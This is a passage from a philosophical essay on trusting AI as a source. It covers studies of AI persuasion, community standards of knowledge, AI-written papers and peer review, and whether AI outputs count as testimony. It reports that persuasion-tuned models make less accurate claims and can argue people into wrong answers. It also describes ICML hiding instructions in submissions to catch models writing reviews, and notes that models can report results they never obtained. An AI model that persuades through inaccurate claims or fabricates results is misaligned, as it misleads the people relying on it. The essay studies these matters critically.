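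The patient cannot find the omission by reading the argument more carefully. She would have to know the subject already, or have reason to think that the stranger would have told her about anything important, which means trusting the stranger as a source. *Believe Me*, an essay about journalism, likewise argues that choosing which facts to leave out of a news story matters as much as choosing which to include. Yudkowsky's concession about counterevidence covers arguers who do not know the missing facts. An arguer who knows them and keeps quiet is harder to guard against, since he can also steer the reader away from the questions that would bring them up.

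### Arguments chosen for their effect

For AI, the most important condition is that nobody chose the argument for its effect on the reader. Suppose a reader thinks a claim is 50% likely to be true, and then reads an argument for it that she finds convincing. If the arguer comes up with arguments she finds convincing for 90% of true claims and 30% of false ones, then out of 100 of each, she will find his arguments convincing for 90 true claims and 30 false ones. Since 90 of these 120 claims are true, she should now be 75% confident.

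Now suppose that the arguer can make a convincing argument for 95% of true claims and 90% of false ones. He will convince her of 95 true claims and 90 false ones, so she should be only 51% confident. Even if the argument is word for word the same in both cases, she should believe it less because of who made it, which screening off was supposed to rule out.

The arguer does not need to be skilled if he can try often enough. The less skilled arguer in the earlier example convinces the reader of a false claim 30% of the time. If he wrote twelve independent arguments for each claim and showed her only the best, he would have at least one convincing argument for 98.6% of false claims and practically all true ones. She would then learn almost nothing about whether a claim is true from being convinced. Real attempts resemble one another, so the effect would be weaker in practice. Lawyers and campaigners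 have always picked their best arguments, but with a language model the extra attempts take almost no effort.

In *The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) trained one model to predict how much a reply would change a person's mind. At each turn of a political conversation, another model wrote at least twelve possible replies, and the person saw the one with the highest predicted effect.

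Real figures for how often people are convinced of true and of false claims are harder to find, because few persuasion experiments use questions with known answers. Schoenegger, Salvi and colleagues (2025) used such questions in *Large Language Models Are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Human Persuaders*. They recruited 1,242 people in the United States, and those who took the quiz chose between two answers to each of ten questions. Some took it alone. Others chatted with a persuader, either a person or Claude 3.5 Sonnet (now an old model), who was randomly assigned to argue for the right answer on some questions and the wrong one on others. The best quiz takers and the best human persuaders earned bonuses.

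On the questions with known answers, quiz takers chose the AI's answer 94% of the time when it was right and 40% of the time when it was wrong. For human persuaders the figures were 90% and 28%. The AI's greater persuasiveness made its success slightly weaker evidence that its answer was right. If right and wrong answers had equally many advocates, an answer that a quiz taker accepted from the AI would be right about 70% of the time, compared with about 76% for one accepted from a human.

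Over the whole quiz, which also included forecasts, people answered correctly 70% of the time on their own, 82% when the AI argued for the truth and 55% when it argued against it. Most people still resisted the AI's case for a wrong answer. But they had no way of knowing whether the AI was arguing for the truth, and the gains and losses roughly cancelled out.

### Persuasiveness and accuracy

Most arguments people meet outside quizzes contain many factual claims, which readers could check in principle but mostly don't. In experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues, 76,977 adults in the United Kingdom talked with one of 19 language models, which tried to move them towards a set position on one of 707 political issues. They rated their agreement from 0 to 100 before and after the conversation. The models used one of several strategies, including storytelling and appeals to the person's moral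 values. Asking the model to give facts and evidence worked best. It moved opinion by 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 when the instructions were only to be as persuasive as possible.

The models' factual claims became less accurate as the models became more persuasive, which weakens the apparent support for the view that reasons should do the persuading. A language model with web search, whose ratings agreed well with those of professional fact-checkers, assessed 466,769 claims from the conversations and rated 81% of them accurate. But one version of GPT-4o made accurate claims 62% of the time when told to emphasize facts, and 78% of the time otherwise. That version was also 3.5 points more persuasive than an older version of GPT-4o, but its share of accurate claims was about 12.5 points lower. The researchers estimated that a system with every feature that aided persuasion would make 22.5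 checkable claims per conversation, of which 30%, or about seven, would be inaccurate. The average conversation had 5.6 such claims, of which 16%, or about one, were inaccurate.

The false claims do not seem to have made the models more persuasive. When the researchers told one model to make up information, it made more false claims but did not become more persuasive. The false claims more likely appear because models that produce a lot of facts run out of true ones. Training some models on earlier successful conversations made them more accurate without making them less persuasive, so the trade-off is not inevitable. Still, the result is uncomfortable because a developer can make a system less truthful just by making it more persuasive, without intending to deceive anyone.

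Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, compared newer models with the best human persuaders they could find. These included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions, who chose the issues, researched them for about eight hours on average and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. The debaters moved people's opinions by 8.3 points, and AI moved them 4.6 points further. Forty-three of the debaters then returned for two four-hour sessions with a tool that showed them what the AI would have said in their place. They improved to 9.7 points, though the gain could have been due to chance, and AI still beat them by about four points.

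The debaters mainly lacked speed. They wrote about 54 words per message and spent a minute and a half on each, while the AI wrote 294 words almost instantly. When the researchers limited the AI to human length and pace, its average number of checkable claims per conversation fell from about 37 to 12, and its advantage over the coached debaters disappeared. Across the groups in these experiments, the number of claims accounted for 89% of the differences in persuasiveness and the number of accurate claims for only 75%, so false claims seem to have been about as persuasive as true ones.

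The participants apparently could not tell the true claims from the false ones. The share of a persuader's claims that were false had almost no correlation (0.05) with participants' sense that the persuader had lied or made things up, and false claims were as strongly associated with a feeling of having learned a lot as true ones were. A reader given an argument with 37 factual claims she cannot assess is taking most of it on the arguer's word, even though it looks like shown reasoning.

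The experiments also let people give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children after talking with either an AI or one of 18 canvassers from a firm that had raised money for the charity for years. Compared with a neutral conversation, AI raised the average gift by 21 pence and the canvassers raised it by 7. AI's advantage therefore extends from stated opinions to behaviour, although people can give a few pence to a charity without changing their beliefs much.

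These were short conversations with strangers, and their effects mostly wore off. When the researchers contacted people again five to ten months later, the AI's effect on political opinions had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. Someone who thinks well of human reasoning could cite both facts in its defense. The decline does make it less likely that one conversation will change someone's beliefs permanently, but people may have forgotten the arguments, including the sound ones, without finding the mistakes.

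### Super-persuasive AI

*The Epistemic Costs of Super-Persuasive AI* (*Philosophy & Technology*, 2026) argues that AI will become far more persuasive than people within our lifetimes, and that technical problems in training make it plausible that such systems will not be reliably truthful. The author concludes that if highly persuasive arguments from these systems become common, people will have a pervasive undercutting defeater for beliefs they form through argument. That is, finding an argument convincing would no longer be much of a reason to accept it. The author also expects such systems to make motivated reasoning worse, presumably because people could get a convincing case for whatever they already wanted to believe.

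The claim about persuasiveness looks reasonable. In *This House Debates AI*, the older model Llama 3.1 roughly matched 20 experienced debaters, winning 51.2% of 100 debates. The newer models that Hackenburg and colleagues tested in 2026 beat every group of people they faced, and none of the 318 estimates for individual human persuaders in the main experiments exceeded the AI average. But "far more persuasive" overstates these results, because an AI writing at human speed only tied with the coached debaters. The loss of accuracy in the 2025 experiments also gives some support to the worry about truthfulness.

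Even so, the conclusion does not quite follow, because the strength of a convincing argument as evidence depends on how much more often the system can convince a reader of true claims than of false ones. Suppose a very persuasive system could convince her of 99% of true claims and 10% of false ones. A convincing argument from it should raise her confidence in a claim from 50% to 91%, whereas one from an ordinary arguer who could convince her of 90% of true claims and 30% of false ones should raise it only to 75%. A system that is untruthful fairly often can still argue more convincingly for true claims than for false ones, as Claude did in the quiz. The defeater is serious only if the system can convince readers of false claims almost as often as true ones. That might well happen on questions where readers have little independent knowledge, but it is unlikely to happen everywhere.

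The extent of the problem also depends on what share of arguments come from such systems. Suppose a reader is 50% confident in a claim and cannot tell ordinary arguers from those who can convince her of almost anything. If a tenth of the arguers she meets are highly skilled in this way, a convincing argument should raise her confidence to about 72% instead of 75%. If half are, it should raise it to 61%. Arguments would therefore lose their value gradually as that share grew, and she could recover much of it by finding out where an argument came from.

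A short proof that readers can check themselves would still keep its full value, as would an argument in a book printed in 1950, at least if no machine picked the book for them. The paper's argument applies most strongly to long arguments with many factual premises, and perhaps to subjects like philosophy, where a persuasive mistake can go unnoticed for a long time. In those areas, readers would have to start asking who made an argument and why.

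### Who supplies the arguments

McKenna (2025), in *Sophistry on steroids*, is much less worried about rationality. He imagines someone who hears many good arguments for lower taxes from a chatbot, thinks them over and becomes less confident that taxes on the rich should rise. McKenna does not see what is irrational about this, since she is responding to reasons. If the arguments rely on data she can't check, she has to consider whether the source is credible. But people also lie and make mistakes, and he sees no general reason to trust AI less than people.

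That seems right for a chatbot that someone asks for information, but it is less convincing for one tuned to persuade. McKenna sets aside misuse by bad actors and considers people who argue for what they believe. But the loss of accuracy that Hackenburg and colleagues found did not depend on bad intentions, so a well-meaning campaign that trains its chatbot to persuade could still give its audience a reason for doubt.

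McKenna mainly worries about who controls the supply of arguments. Most disputed questions have good arguments on several sides, and no one can think of them all on their own. People depend on what he calls a "marketplace of arguments", in which the media, universities, think tanks and other people supply them. Ideally, the supply is a fair sample of the arguments that exist. But AI can produce arguments in huge numbers, and only a few companies can afford to build the leading models. McKenna fears that these companies could decide which arguments most people encounter. He compares AI systems to the sophists of ancient Greece, whom people could hire to argue for anything, but a few companies could now control vast numbers of them.

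This problem would remain even if every argument were good. Suppose there are ten good arguments for a policy and ten against, and a reader sees all ten in favour but only two against. She may judge each of the twelve correctly and still end up far too confident in the policy, and she could not tell from those twelve that eight others are missing. The defeater in the super-persuasion paper is a reason to doubt that a convincing argument is a good one, whereas McKenna's worry applies even when she is right that it is good.

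McKenna doubted that AI would ever be much more persuasive than people, because people are naturally wary of attempts to influence them. The 2026 results count against this, but his argument needs only that AI is about as persuasive as people and much cheaper.

His assumption that only a few companies could do this looks weaker. Hackenburg and colleagues made a small open model at least as persuasive as a version of GPT-4o, a leading commercial model at the time, by selecting its most persuasive replies. A political group could run a model of that size cheaply. There would then be many competing suppliers, which would be better for balance and possibly worse for accuracy. The big companies would still have the advantage of running the chatbots that people already consult.

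A reader can help correct a biased supply of arguments by asking the chatbot for the best case against what it just said. This takes a few seconds, and a system that will argue for any position will also argue for the opposite one. But she has to think to ask, and the request works less well if the company has restricted which positions its model will defend.

### How labels change judgment

Telling readers that an argument came from an AI may not be enough to protect them. *Label Over Logic* (Nahar, Tripto and colleagues, 2026) tested how such labels affect people's judgment of reasoning. In the study, 505 people in the United States rated the logic of 32 comments on news stories. Half of the comments contained a fallacy, such as the argument that a practice must be right because it is traditional. Different groups saw the same comments with different labels, and one group saw no label.

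On a five-point scale, people rated the fallacious comments 3.35 on average when the label said a human had written them, 2.53 when it said an AI had, and 2.40 when there was no label. They rated the sound comments about the same under every label. So the human label made people more lenient towards fallacious comments, rather than the AI label making them unusually harsh. People who saw the human label, or one saying that a human had written the comment with AI assistance, also spent about three minutes less on the task.

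People who believe in judging arguments on their merits would welcome the results for the sound comments. The results for the fallacious ones are a problem for screening off, which assumes that a reader can assess an argument first and consider its source separately. Here the supposed source changed how well people assessed the argument.

The evidence is mixed on whether knowing that AI is involved protects people from persuasion. *The Thin Line Between Comprehension and Persuasion in LLMs* (2025) reports that people who knew or suspected that AI was involved were more critical of the arguments, and the survey *Persuasion with Large Language Models* (2024) cites work in which an AI label made arguments less persuasive. But Hackenburg and colleagues cite research that found no such reduction, and the magazine Reason described an experiment with GPT-4 in which people who thought they were debating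 an AI moved further towards agreement. In Schoenegger and colleagues' quiz, about 91% of the people paired with the AI recognised it as one, and it still misled them more often than human persuaders misled others.

The results may be mixed partly because an AI label does not give readers the information they need. A mathematician who asks a model for a proof would have to use the same label as a campaign that shows voters the most effective of twelve replies. To decide how much weight to give a convincing argument, readers need to know what the people behind it were trying to achieve and how many other arguments they tried first.

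## The view that authority comes from community standards

The third view bases authority on standing in a community that enforces standards that make selective reporting harder. A single reader can rarely find out how many arguments someone tried before settling on the one she is reading, but research communities have ways to find out. Many medical journals, for example, refuse to publish a clinical trial unless its organisers registered it in advance, which makes it harder to run several trials and report only the best.

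A modest version of the view is that communities catch mistakes that individuals miss, which a reliabilist can accept. A more ambitious version is that without a community there would be no standards to meet, so nobody could be right or wrong about anything. There is a serious argument for the ambitious version, though it sounds extreme.

### Seeming right and being right

The argument comes from Ludwig Wittgenstein, who thought it impossible that only one person had ever followed a rule, and only once. In a passage that Coliva quotes in *Wittgenstein and Social Epistemology*, he wrote that following a rule, like playing chess, is a custom. The philosopher Martin Kusch built a theory of knowledge on this idea in *Knowledge by Agreement* (2002).

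Suppose a woman who lives alone makes it a rule to go running every morning. One day she wakes up with a hangover and decides that the rule doesn't cover hangovers. Later she decides that it doesn't cover days when relatives are visiting. She thinks she has never broken her rule, only worked out what it requires. Since nobody else has a say in what it requires, whatever seems right to her is right, and it makes no sense to say that she got it wrong. If she had made the rule with her husband, he could tell her that a hangover is no excuse, and what seems right to her could differ from what is right.

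Kusch thinks all standards work like this, including standards of evidence. Nobody who adopts a standard foresees every case, so people must decide whether each new case is enough like the old ones. Someone can follow a standard only if she can fail to follow it, and Kusch argues that only other people's judgments make failure possible. He distinguishes following a rule from acting in accordance with it. For example, many tourists on the London Underground stand on the right of the escalator without having read the signs, so they act in accordance with the rule but don't follow it.

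A doctor alone on a night shift still belongs to a profession whose members would correct her, so her physical isolation is not a problem. Most philosophers who accept the argument require only that a person once learned from others the difference between seeming right and being right. Kusch also requires that the person now belong to a group whose other members follow the same rule.

Kusch concludes that knowledge is a social status, like being married. A registrar marries two people by declaring them married, and in Kusch's view people make something knowledge by agreeing on it. In a review of Kusch's book, Faulkner (2006) says its central thesis is that a belief is justified if and only if the community believes it to be justified.

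The argument has some force against a simple account of reliability. Before anyone can say that an AI system is right about 95 heart recordings in 100, someone has to decide what the right answers are, and researchers commonly use the diagnoses that a panel of cardiologists agreed on. The cardiologists also had to decide which irregularities count as one condition and which as two. The system's record therefore partly measures agreement with a community, and a reliabilist who cites it relies on that community's standards.

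### What the argument assumes

Kusch's critics have tried to describe someone who follows a rule without ever having met another person. In one example, a castaway decorates his walls with a repeated pattern of dots and dashes. He notices four dots where the pattern has three, looks annoyed and rubs one out. Kusch replies, following Meredith Williams, that nothing in this behaviour distinguishes correcting a mistake from changing the pattern, since the annoyance could be rebellion against the old pattern. Simon Blackburn suggested that a person's past and future selves could serve as a community, since she can compare today's judgment with yesterday's. But her past selves cannot object, and her present self always decides which judgment is correct.

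These replies work fairly well for patterns and running, where the rule-maker can change her mind about what she wants, but much less well for claims about the world. Suppose the castaway predicts that the tide will cover a certain rock by noon, and at noon the rock is dry. He can decide that "noon" meant something later, but he can also just be wrong, and he may drown if he keeps redefining his terms. Kusch discusses a similar case, in which a castaway discovers that he has lost his colour vision because he can no longer find his dried fruit in the red pots. Kusch answers that anyone who can reason his way to that discovery must already have the concept of correctness. That may be true, but it concerns where people get the concept and does not show that they need others to apply it.

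If a person alone cannot tell seeming right from being right, it is unclear how a whole community could. Kusch, following Donna Summerfield, answers that it is enough that each member of a community can be wrong in the others' judgment. He accepts that what seems right to almost everyone is the most anyone can get. Henderson, in a review of *Knowledge by Agreement*, finds this hard to believe, and points out that Robert Brandom, who also grounds standards in social practice, insists that everyone in a community can agree and be wrong. Henderson's example is the ancient consensus, now reversed, that the heavens move in unchanging circles. If agreement makes a claim true, either the heavens changed their motion or the ancients meant something else by their words. Neither option is attractive, and most people would say instead that the ancients were mistaken.

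The argument makes it plausible that people need others in order to acquire standards and settle what their words apply to. It does not establish that agreement makes a factual claim true. That conclusion would require assuming that only other people can correct a mistake, but people also discover their mistakes from events such as tides and heart attacks.

### Longino's four norms

Helen Longino's version of the view does not depend on this assumption. In *Science as Social Knowledge* (1990), she argues that a fact is evidence for a hypothesis only in light of background assumptions that connect the two. One of her examples is chipped stones from early human sites. Researchers who assumed that men's hunting drove human evolution took the stones for hunting tools, while others took them for tools that women used to gather and prepare plants, and neither group was misreading the stones.

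Some background assumptions have no evidence behind them, and people often don't notice making them. A scientist who checks her own reasoning will rely on the same assumptions. Longino concludes that the only safeguard is criticism from people who assume something else. In *Conversation with Helen Longino* (De Toffoli, 2025), she says that others have to take up and respond to criticism, not just hear it voiced.

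A community therefore has to meet certain conditions before its agreement should count as knowledge. Longino's *The Social Dimensions of Scientific Knowledge* (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, 2002) lists four such conditions.

A community must have public venues for criticism, such as journals and conferences, which help researchers catch mistakes they cannot see themselves. A cardiologist who has only treated men may not realise that she is assuming women's hearts behave the same way, and rereading her own paper will not reveal the assumption.

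A community must show uptake, meaning that its beliefs change over time in response to criticism. People tend to defend what they have already said in public, and objections published in a journal do no good if everyone ignores them. Science often does badly at uptake. According to the Encyclopedia, researchers rarely try to replicate one another's results, and contradicted findings stay in the literature. It took 12 years to debunk Andrew Wakefield's 1998 claim of a link between a childhood vaccine and autism.

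A community must have publicly recognised standards that critics can appeal to. Otherwise, people can easily demand a large trial from an opponent while accepting a few promising cases for their own claims, without noticing the double standard. Shared standards also protect the person criticised, who can reply that an objection is irrelevant by those standards.

The last norm, tempered equality of intellectual authority, is the most disputed. Anyone's perspective should initially count as capable of contributing, although people can lose this standing if they fail to engage with criticism. The norm guards against assumptions that everyone in a powerful group shares. Such a group can hold conferences, answer objections and apply its standards strictly without anyone questioning those assumptions. Goldman complained that Longino had quietly restricted the norm to "qualified practitioners",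 as Wray (1999) reports in *A Defense of Longino's Social Epistemology*. The restriction seems unavoidable, because a physics journal can't give every member of the public an equal hearing. But the people who decide who is qualified will usually be those whose assumptions most need questioning.

Peer review, in which other researchers assess work before publication, is the best-known institution of this kind, and it meets the norms only partly. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy cites a 2013 literature review that documents bias based on gender, language, nationality and prestige, as well as disagreement among reviewers of the same paper. Longino can treat these as failures to meet her norms, but they mean that a reader can't infer from "peer-reviewed" that a claim has survived the criticism she describes.

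### The astrologers' guild

A guild of astrologers could have a journal, difficult examinations and a disciplinary board that expels members who miscalculate the position of Saturn. It might enforce its standards more strictly than some medical associations do, and its members' predictions about people's lives would still be worthless. If standing in a community were enough for authority, these astrologers would seem to have it.

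Goldman's general position explains what is wrong with the guild. In *Social Epistemology* (Goldman, 1999), he argues that people should judge a social practice by whether it increases true belief, which he measures in degrees. He sees no intellectual value in agreement itself, and remarks that a consensus that the earth is flat would be no great achievement. If a practice raises someone's confidence in a true claim from 40% to 80%, she gains, and if it does the same for a false claim, she loses as much. A guild that raised its readers' confidence by this amount in ten claims, of which five were true, would therefore give them no net benefit.

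This is a clear test, and it can rank peer review against other practices, such as open comment or prediction markets. But it requires a way to find out which claims are true, and people can only use the methods they already accept, so the astrologers could presumably run Goldman's test with their own methods and pass.

Longino has two replies to the case of the guild. The first is that acceptance by a community isn't enough. In *What's Social about Social Epistemology?* (2021), she says that scientific knowledge must both conform to its intended object and have won acceptance through criticism in a community that meets her norms. "Conform" is broader than "be true", because a map can represent a city well enough for some purpose without being true or false. Astrological predictions don't conform to people's lives. The second reply is that the guild fails the norms. To meet them, it would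 have to listen to astronomers and statisticians and change its beliefs in response, and it would then soon stop teaching astrology.

Philip Kitcher charged Longino with relativism, the view that a community's standards determine what counts as knowledge or justification, and that no standards are correct independently of any community. He thought she had reduced truth to a kind of acceptance. Wray answers that she distinguishes knowledge from opinion, and that people choose how to classify things but not which description is right within a classification. Freedman still concludes, in *Diversity and the Fate of Objectivity* (2009), that objectivity as Longino understands it amounts to agreement about local standards.

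Wray seems to be right about Kitcher's charge, but the requirement of conformity creates a problem for the community view. It excludes the astrologers because they are wrong, which is much the same reason Goldman excludes them. The four norms are then left to distinguish a claim that happens to be right from one that people have good grounds to accept. An isolated guild could be right about something by luck, and Longino could deny that its members knew it.

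In *Relativism in the Sociology of Scientific Knowledge Revisited*, Kusch defends relativism but denies that relativists have to regard all standards as equally valid. His example is Cardinal Bellarmine, who relied on Scripture against Galileo's claim that the earth moves. The philosopher Paul Boghossian had argued that Bellarmine would have been incoherent if he had treated Scripture as a basic source of evidence about the heavens while trusting his eyes about everything else. Kusch replies that Bellarmine had reasons for the difference, since the physics of the day held that different laws governed the heavens and the earth, and nobody could then observe the earth's motion. Kusch rejects that reasoning, as people do today, but he denies that they can reject it from a neutral position, independent of their own standards.

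On this account, Kusch can call astrology worthless by the standards he shares with most of his readers, but astrologers can say the same of cardiology by their own standards, and he has no further standard to show that he is right. Defenders of absolute standards may try to use those standards to justify them, but Kusch points out that their opponents can argue in a circle just as well. Goldman (2009), in a later paper also called *Social Epistemology*, replies that anyone who objects that circular justification is illegitimate is appealing to a fact about what justifies what, and relativists deny that there are such facts. This is a good point against relativists who rely on the objection. Kusch can reply that he is using the absolutists' own rule against them, so probably neither side wins the exchange.

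The patient can decide whether to believe the astrologer or the cardiologist without first settling whether Kusch or Goldman is right. Astrologers and cardiologists agree on what counts as dying before the age of 50, and both make predictions about it. Someone could collect 1,000 predictions from each group and count how many came true. The count relies on shared standards, so Kusch can accept it, and it measures true predictions, so Goldman can too. People in real disputes over whom to believe usually share much more common ground than Galileo and the cardinal did.

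### An AI-written paper

One case shows how Longino's norms apply to AI. *The AI Scientist-v2* (Yamada et al., 2025) describes a system from Sakana AI that proposes hypotheses, runs machine-learning experiments and writes them up. With the organisers' agreement, the company submitted three manuscripts written by the system to a workshop at the International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR), a leading AI conference. Reviewers knew that some submissions might come from an AI, but not which. One manuscript received scores of 6, 7 and 6, high enough for acceptance, and the researchers withdrew it as planned.

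The manuscript could meet the norm of public venues about as well as any other paper. People had to arrange its submission, but reviewers could then criticise it in the usual way and hold it to the field's shared standards. An AI-written paper could even do better than most here, because a computer can log every experiment it runs, including the failures, and the developers can publish the log. Readers could then see how many attempts came before the one that worked. People at the company chose which three manuscripts to send, so the scores are weak evidence of the quality of the system's typical output.

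Uptake of criticism is divided between the system and its sponsors. Current models can answer a reviewer's objections and revise a paper, often faster than a person would. But a correction made in one conversation does not automatically affect the next paper the model writes. Yamada and colleagues found that their system had credited a well-known type of neural network to the wrong source. To stop such a mistake from recurring, engineers have to retrain the model or give it a lasting record of the correction. If the mistake turns up after publication, people have to retract the paper.

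The manuscript's claims can get an equal hearing, especially if reviewers don't know where they came from, but the system does not have the standing that tempered equality describes. A researcher keeps that standing by responding to criticism over many years, while a company may replace a model after a few months. The norm is also meant to bring in different perspectives, but 1,000 papers from one model may share the same unnoticed assumptions. Longino told De Toffoli that AI makes as many mistakes as humans and needs correcting. She could imagine other AI systems doing the correcting, but did not know how anyone would build one that brings different perspectives into conversation. Using models from several developers would be a start, though they learn from much of the same text.

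Failing this last norm matters less than it may seem, because the norms apply to communities and not to each source. If cardiologists criticise an AI-written paper thoroughly and its conclusions survive, they can know those conclusions on Longino's account. Researchers may also have reviewed the system that produced the patient's diagnosis, but nobody has put the diagnosis itself through such criticism.

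### Peer review under AI-written submissions

Critics also need time to read, and AI makes papers much quicker to write than to assess. In *Scientific production in the era of large language models*, Kusumegi and colleagues (2025) estimated that researchers who began using language models then produced between about 24% and 89% more papers, depending on their field and background. They also found support for Tao's point about good writing. Complex prose used to be associated with better papers, but among papers written with a model's help it was associated with worse ones.

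ICLR received about 19,500 submissions for its 2026 meeting, up from about 11,600 the year before. Pangram Labs, which sells software for detecting AI text, analyzed the papers and their reviews, and *Nature* reported the results in November 2025. The company classed about 1% of the papers as fully AI-generated, but 21% of the roughly 76,000 reviews. Detectors make mistakes, and AI does not explain the whole increase in submissions, because the field was growing quickly anyway. Still, the larger problem at that conference seems to have been overworked reviewers using AI to write their reviews, rather than AI-generated papers.

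In October 2025 the preprint repository arXiv stopped accepting computer science survey articles and position papers unless a journal or conference had already peer-reviewed them, because language models had made such papers so easy to produce. For its 2026 meeting, ICLR let authors and reviewers use language models if they disclosed it and took responsibility for the result. The International Conference on Machine Learning barred some of its 2026 reviewers from using language models. To enforce the ban, the organisers hid instructions in the submitted files that would make a model insert particular phrases into its review. They caught 506 reviewers who had agreed to the ban and broken it, and rejected 497 papers connected with them.

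This is a full community check, with a public standard and a real penalty, but it punishes people for using a model rather than for writing a bad review. A careful reviewer who asks a model to find gaps in a proof may serve the author better than a tired one who works alone. In a randomised trial of about 20,000 reviews at ICLR 2025, Thakkar and colleagues (2025) had an AI system privately send some reviewers suggestions for improving vague or mistaken comments. About 27% of those reviewers revised their reviews.

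In that trial the AI criticised the reviewers, but people still decided what to say about the paper. If reviewers instead submit whatever a model writes, an author may receive three reports that look independent but come from the same model. On Longino's account this is worse than three weak human reports, because three people would at least have different blind spots. An editor could reduce the problem by asking which model each reviewer used and counting reports from the same model as one opinion.

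## Whether a system that cannot be held accountable can testify

When the International Conference on Machine Learning caught reviewers breaking its ban on language models, it rejected papers connected with those reviewers. It could not penalize the models in a comparable way, because they have no papers to reject. Several philosophers think that a source that can't be held accountable for what it says does not really make claims, so nobody can believe anything on its word.

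If they are right, the patient with the irregular heartbeat cannot take the AI system's word for her diagnosis, however accurate it is, and needs a person who is accountable for it.

### Commitments and entitlements

The argument draws on the American philosopher Robert Brandom, who explains the meaning of a claim by the commitments people take on when they make it. Someone who says that a pipe is pure copper commits herself to its conducting electricity, and she cannot then call it aluminium. She also commits herself to giving reasons if someone challenges her. If her reasons are good enough, other people treat her as entitled to the claim. They can then use it in their own reasoning and refer anyone who doubts it to her.

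Whether speakers mean what they say depends partly on how they act. In one of Brandom's examples, a two-year-old confidently announces that the house is on fire. The child doesn't run, or know that the words call for any such action, and so doesn't really mean them. We would expect an explanation from an adult who said the same thing and then sat down to dinner.

Brandom also imagines a parrot that squawks "That is red!" whenever it sees something red. The parrot may be as accurate as a person, and a listener can infer from the squawk that something red is nearby, as she could from a light sensor. But Brandom denies that the parrot has told her so, because it doesn't know that red things are coloured or that they are not green, and nobody can ask it to give reasons. If a person had said the same words, she could reason from the claim itself and not just from the fact that the words were uttered.

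### The testimony gap

Sparrow and Flenady (2025), in *The Testimony Gap*, apply this picture to AI. Their argument has four steps:

1. To assert something is to perform an act, and whoever performs it must answer for it.
2. Machines are not moral agents and cannot answer for their acts.
3. Machines therefore cannot assert anything, so their outputs are not testimony.
4. Their outputs can justify a belief only if one or more people accept responsibility for them.

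Most philosophers who write about the ethics of AI accept the second step. Sparrow and Flenady accept it because they think responsibility makes sense only for something that could feel remorse and that people could punish. They doubt that anyone could tell whether a thing that looked like a filing cabinet felt remorse. The argument doesn't depend on this particular reason for the second step, so readers who dislike it can substitute another.

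Philosophers already used the term "responsibility gap" for cases where a machine does harm and the only people to blame could hardly have foreseen it. Sparrow and Flenady describe a matching gap in testimony. Either a person vouches for the machine, perhaps with little ability to check it, or its output is worthless as evidence. They think few people have noticed this gap because someone has nearly always vouched for the machine already. For example, a patient who believes a hospital's AI system is relying on the hospital. They also point to the debate about autonomous weapons, where people object to machines that decide whom to kill. A machine that only lists targets would be no better if soldiers routinely attacked them.

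A language model is much less like a parrot than the comparison suggests, because it can work out that red things are coloured and not green. Sparrow and Flenady reply that ChatGPT cannot stop at a red light, or take the blame for failing to stop. The point about stopping is weak, since driverless cars stop at red lights, so their reply depends mostly on the claim that ChatGPT cannot take the blame.

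The fourth step is the hardest to accept. Brandom allows that a listener can learn from the parrot that something red is nearby, so an output can be good evidence without being testimony. Sparrow and Flenady seem to agree, because they say that a person may watch a machine for a long time, conclude that its outputs track something, and form beliefs on that basis, though she is responsible for doing so. But then the person who accepts responsibility can be the believer herself. The same is true of every belief, including one about a tree's age formed by counting its rings, so this requirement puts no special restriction on AI. If they mean instead that someone else must vouch for the output before she has any reason to believe it, the parrot is a counterexample.

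The third step could still be right. If it is, the patient's reason for believing the system differs in kind from her reason for believing her doctor, but it need not be weaker.

### Why Koskinen thinks nobody can vouch for opaque AI

Even if vouching would close the gap, it is not obvious that anyone is in a position to vouch. *We have no satisfactory social epistemology of AI-based science* (Koskinen, 2023) raises this problem for research teams. Most philosophers who study such teams accept what Koskinen calls the necessary trust view. Like Hardwig, they hold that scientists who cannot check their colleagues' work have to trust them in the strong sense, since colleagues could invent data or steal ideas. Scientists also have to trust one another with decisions that involve values, such as how many false alarms to accept in order to miss fewer real cases. Peer review reduces the need for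 trust but doesn't remove it, because somebody has to trust the reviewers.

Traditional instruments fit this view easily. A biologist who does not know how her microscope works trusts the designers who do. But many AI systems are opaque even to their developers. Nobody understands how these systems reach their results well enough to take full responsibility for them, so the chain of trust ends at a system that people can rely on but not trust.

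In one of Koskinen's examples of what can go wrong, researchers designed a small, round, brightly coloured patch that made image classifiers report a toaster, whatever else was in the scene. They had a theory about why it worked, but the reason was not entirely clear.

She considers several solutions. Developers could make systems easier to understand, but this may make them less useful. They could instead build a second, simpler model to explain the first one's results, but nobody can guarantee that the explanation matches what the first model did. Durán and Formanek argue that testing can justify reliance on an opaque system. She thinks this describes well what scientists actually do, but rejects it as a solution because it does not distinguish trust from reliance and leaves out responsibility.

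Other philosophers treat scientists and their instruments as parts of a larger whole. Ronald Giere held that the Hubble telescope and the people who run it produce knowledge together, but that only the people are agents. This works for Hubble because it is someone's job to know whether each piece of equipment is functioning properly. Koskinen thinks nobody knows an opaque AI system well enough to do that job. Orestis Palermos and Duncan Pritchard allow a scientist and an instrument to form a single extended agent, provided the scientist can respond when something goes wrong. A scientist would notice if a classifier labeled a seagull as a toaster, but could easily miss a subtler error.

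Andy Clark argues that people need not monitor a device that has become part of their thinking, because they don't monitor their own memories. Koskinen replies that scientists don't accept an AI system's results automatically, as they would have to if it were part of their minds in Clark's sense. Researchers don't accept memories automatically either. Historians, for instance, don't take people's recollections as evidence without question. A scientist may arrive at an idea in a way she can't explain, but she then has to give a public justification that others can examine. A result from an opaque system may have no such justification.

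This last point is Koskinen's best, and it also limits the problem. She agrees with Eamon Duede that opacity does no harm when AI only suggests a hypothesis and scientists justify it by other means. If a model proposes a drug and the drug then succeeds in a trial, nobody has to vouch for the model's reasoning.

Her answer to Durán and Formanek is less convincing. It shows that their account conflicts with the necessary trust view, but a reliabilist can conclude that the view needs changing. Scientists need to trust their colleagues because colleagues can betray them, for example by inventing data to win a promotion. A classifier that reads heart recordings won't do this, but a language model that writes up experiments can report results it never obtained, so readers need protection against something very like fraud. Decisions about values are a real worry, but people can often see their effects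 without knowing how the system works. If tests show that a system misses 2 sick patients in 100 and raises false alarms about 10 healthy ones in 100, a hospital can decide whether that is acceptable.

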